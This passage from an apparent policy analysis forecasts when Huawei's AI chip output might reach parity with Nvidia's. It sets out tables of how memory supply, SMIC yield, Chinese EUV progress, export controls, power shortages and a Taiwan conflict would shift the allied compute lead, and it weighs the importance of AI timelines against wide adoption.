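and the two companies would produce equal amounts of compute around 2041. This is an illustration from two companies, not a forecast for China and the allied countries, which both have other chip designers. Adding those designers would change the date less than one might expect. Even a starting ratio twice as large would delay parity by only two years.

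The choice of measure changes the date more. Measured by memory speed, Nvidia's lead falls from 71 times to 32 times, which would bring parity around 2037. Counting Huawei's foreign and non-HBM memory in 2026 but not in 2028 makes the lead grow, so the formula gives no parity date.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Nvidia's output in 2028 is 6 to 8 times Huawei's in 2030. But Nvidia's output more than quadruples between 2026 and 2028. If it grew at the same rate for another two years, it would reach about 435 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 24 to 36 times Huawei's output that year.

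| Assumptions | Nvidia's lead in 2030 | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| The lead keeps halving every two years | 50 | 2041 |
| Optimistic Huawei output; Nvidia stays at its 2028 level | 6–8 | 2031–32 |
| Optimistic Huawei output, and the same fast growth afterwards; Nvidia keeps its 2026–28 growth | 24–36 | 2034–37 |
| Optimistic Huawei output, then Huawei's 2026–28 growth; Nvidia keeps its own | 24–36 | 2039–40 |
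| Optimistic Huawei output, then the same growth as Nvidia | 24–36 | never |

A burst of Chinese memory production before 2030 would bring parity forward by only a year or two if growth then returned to its earlier pace. Reaching parity in the mid-2030s requires Huawei to keep roughly quadrupling its output every year. It could do that between 2028 and 2030 because China would be expanding HBM production from a very small base, but that advantage disappears as the base grows.

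None of these growth rates can last until 2041. If they did, Nvidia would be making more than a trillion H100-equivalents a year by then. If one year's chips received all the electricity that the United States, the EU and Japan generated in 2024, each H100-equivalent would get less than a watt. Nvidia's GB200 needs about 900 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling, so chips would have to become more than a thousand times as energy-efficient.

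Parity therefore depends on which side slows first. Allied growth could slow around 2030 if power connections or EUV machines run short. If Nvidia's output grew by only 50% a year from 2030 while Huawei kept its 2026–28 pace, parity would come in about 2036. If Huawei's growth slowed to 50% a year instead, perhaps because SMIC could not get more DUV machines, Nvidia's lead would start growing again.

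### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below shows how each change, made on its own, would affect the allied lead. A multiplier of 1.5 means the lead would be one and a half times as large as without the change, and 0.5 means it would be half as large.

| Change | Effect on the allied lead | Rough multiplier | Years affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's yield stays at 50% instead of reaching 75% | widens | 1.5 | 2030–35 |
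| China has capacity for 1.4 million memory wafers a month in 2030, not 2 million | widens | 1.4 | around 2030 |
| Chinese factories adopt domestic EUV machines on a large scale | narrows | down to 0.5 | after 2037; early 2030s at the earliest |
| China imports 3 million H200s in one year | narrows | 0.25 | year of sale, then fading over three to six years |
| Allied tool controls stop SMIC's expansion in mid-2027 | widens | 3.5 | from 2028, largest in the mid-2030s |
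| A third of new American chips have no power | narrows | 0.8 | 2028 to the early 2030s |
| Allied chip purchases halve in 2027 instead of doubling | narrows | 0.55 | 2027 to the early 2030s |
| War or blockade leaves 5% of allied chip production | narrows | 0.05 | at once, for three years or more if the factories are destroyed |

These sizes are rough, and they do not all measure the same lead. The yield and tool figures compare supplies of working chips, the investment figure compares installed compute, and most of the others compare compute added in a year. The sizes also do not account for likelihood, even though power delays are already happening and a war over Taiwan may never happen.

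A war over Taiwan, chip sales and tool controls have three of the four largest effects, and all three depend mainly on governments. Yield, memory and power each change the lead by less than a factor of two. The choice of unit changes it more than any of these. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced compute as China in 2026, depending on whether it rated Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their performance on eight-bit or four-bit numbers.

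SMIC's yield is uncertain even today. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that the yield on SMIC's Ascend production line had risen from 20% to 40% in about a year. Goldman assumes 23% for 2026, and a steady rise from there to its 2030 figure would not reach 40% until about 2028. The two numbers may refer to different chips, or the newspaper's anonymous sources may have overstated the yield. For now the difference hardly affects the number of processors with Chinese HBM, because memory is much scarcer than processor dies. Yield will matter much more if China succeeds in increasing HBM production.

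The number of Chinese EUV machines will matter as much as the date of the first one, and forecasters disagree on the date. TrendForce reports that UBS considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within ten years and thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project points out that this label would also fit ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019, so useful production could still come much later than 2030.

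If China had 20 EUV machines as fast as ASML's, they could support less than 6 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin processors a year, by Patel's figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt. ASML's customers already have about 300 machines. China would need to build hundreds of EUV machines before they changed the balance much. Tom's Hardware reports that the first of China's simpler DUV machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. Published yields and speeds from these tests would be better evidence than another prototype.

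The figure for chip sales includes the newer chips that allied buyers would lose. IFP calculated that if the supply of HBM3E memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s. Other buyers would then lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

### Assumptions that move together

The multipliers can't simply be combined, because changing one assumption often changes another. For example, selling more American chips to China would increase its compute immediately but could weaken demand for domestic chips. Huawei would lose few sales as a result while it lacks enough memory to make all the chips its customers want.

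The effect on Huawei's software could last longer. Epoch AI describes how leading AI companies helped Nvidia by using its chips intensively and exposing faults, which Nvidia then fixed in its software and its next designs. Export controls move more Chinese work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei could start to benefit in the same way. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they wanted, many would do less work on Ascend. A scenario with large chip sales in the late 2020s should therefore include somewhat slower improvement at Huawei afterwards.

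Tool controls and yield are also linked. After October 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines, while their Japanese and Dutch competitors only had to withdraw staff with American passports. SMIC still had Japanese and Dutch help when its yield reportedly rose. Goujon and colleagues consider this difference a serious gap in American strategy. The foreign toolmakers reply that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on their machines would take over the work and help China depend less on foreign toolmakers. If a servicing ban worked as intended, it would both lower yield and slow expansion, so China would lose more than the table's figure for stopping expansion alone.

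Tool controls could either speed up or delay Chinese lithography. They would guarantee customers for domestic machines, but delays in the supply of Japanese parts already limit how many DUV machines China can build. AI Futures Project also warns that controls on other equipment could leave China without production lines advanced enough to test an EUV machine properly. The benefit to Chinese toolmakers would probably come later than the harm, because chipmakers would have to accept years of poor results before the machines improved.

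A new control can raise Chinese imports before it lowers them if buyers learn of it in advance. News that Washington was considering controls on HBM appeared six months before the rules, which gave Huawei time to build its stockpile. Chinese factories could likewise buy machines and spare parts before the MATCH Act's deadline for allies. Forecasters who rely on a few months of trade data could mistake such a surge for a trend.

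On the allied side, some problems would partly offset others. If investment fell, companies would order fewer chips and the power shortage would shrink, so adding the losses from lower investment and scarce power would count some chips twice. More memory would worsen the power shortage, because the extra processors would need power too.

A war over Taiwan would change almost every row at once. The United States would presumably end chip sales to China and press its allies to stop selling tools and parts. China would probably withhold minerals. Chinese factories that rely on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals would also lose output once they had used up their stocks. The multiplier of 0.05 assumes that Chinese production is unharmed, so it overstates how far the lead would fall. If Chinese output halved, the multiplier would be 0.1.

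### When decisive progress happens

The most important assumption may be when AI systems begin to speed up their own development dramatically. In 2025, AI Futures Project expected this to happen in 2027 and 2028, which it considered the crucial period for AI. It argued that China would not have a fully domestic chip supply chain until 2030 at the earliest, and that strict controls on tools and components could delay it to between 2035 and 2040. On that schedule, Chinese chip factories would matter little. The group agreed that China would be in a strong position if the acceleration came in the 2030s instead.

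The group's more recent forecasts for Chinese lithography support the later dates for chip independence. Independence also doesn't guarantee parity, since a country could make every part of its AI processors and still produce far fewer of them than its rivals.

AI Futures Project thought that chip controls could decide whether the American lead was slight in 2027 and almost gone by 2030, or stayed strong beyond 2035. The first outcome looks too favourable to China if it refers to compute. Europe 2031 reports that the group now assumes the United States has 87% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and China has 11%, and that these shares will be 84% and 16% by the end of the decade. The United States would still have more than five times as much compute as China. Its lead in AI models could shrink much more than its lead in compute, because Chinese developers can copy methods and may concentrate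 their chips in fewer projects.

The Nvidia and Huawei illustration shows how much the date matters. If Nvidia's lead kept halving every two years, it would fall from 100 times Huawei's output in 2028 to 25 times in 2032 and about 6 times in 2036. Huawei would match Nvidia's 2028 output in about 2032, so a hundredfold gap would amount to a delay of little more than four years. The allied side benefits from its current lead if that delay makes China miss the period when AI transforms research and military power, but China gets another chance with much better supplies if nothing irreversible happens in those four years.

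Anthropic argues for acting early. It says the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable AI by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling and other evasions of export controls and prevented Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. The lead it estimates is much shorter than the four-year delay in Chinese chip output, which makes sense because Chinese developers also use foreign chips and learn from foreign models.

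Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepts that timing should decide the policy but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if AI that far surpasses people is not close, strict controls mainly cost American companies sales and leave the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. Its evidence was a plateau in AI progress, which was a poor reading of the trend in February 2026 and has become untenable given the rapid progress since. The conditional argument still has some force, because fast progress does not prove that a lead of a year or two would be permanent.

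### Being first or using AI more

The main alternative to the race view is that countries gain most from using AI widely over many years. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. If the adoption view is right, a country that puts adequate AI into its factories, vehicles and public services could gain more than one with a better model that it uses less.

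AI Futures Project's own argument about leaking secrets supports part of this view. If rivals can copy most discoveries within a year or so, being first brings a lasting advantage only if the leader can do something in that year that the others cannot undo. An AI system that rapidly designed better AI systems might make that possible, but a somewhat better chatbot or coding assistant would not. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI progress will give the leader such an opportunity, and forecasts of chips and electricity can't settle that.

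Wide use of AI would suit several of China's strengths, including its spare generating capacity, its engineers and its large manufacturing sector. It would also make memory speed more important, and Huawei is less far behind in memory speed. But running AI on a large scale still takes a lot of chips, and Nvidia's expected lead is large even in memory speed. For the rest of the 2020s, a contest to use AI most widely would favour the allied side too, unless China could get much more work out of each chip or buy many more foreign ones.

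The advantage could shift in the 2030s because recent production makes up most of a rapidly growing total. At Nvidia's 2026–28 growth rate, more than three quarters of all the compute it had ever produced would come from the latest two years. If the outcome depended on use, the 2026 lead would matter very little by 2036 unless it had helped the allies grow faster. It might do that by letting them run more AI systems to design chips, improve factories and write software. China could use AI for the same purposes, including to develop lithography machines, so faster AI progress could also bring forward its chip independence.
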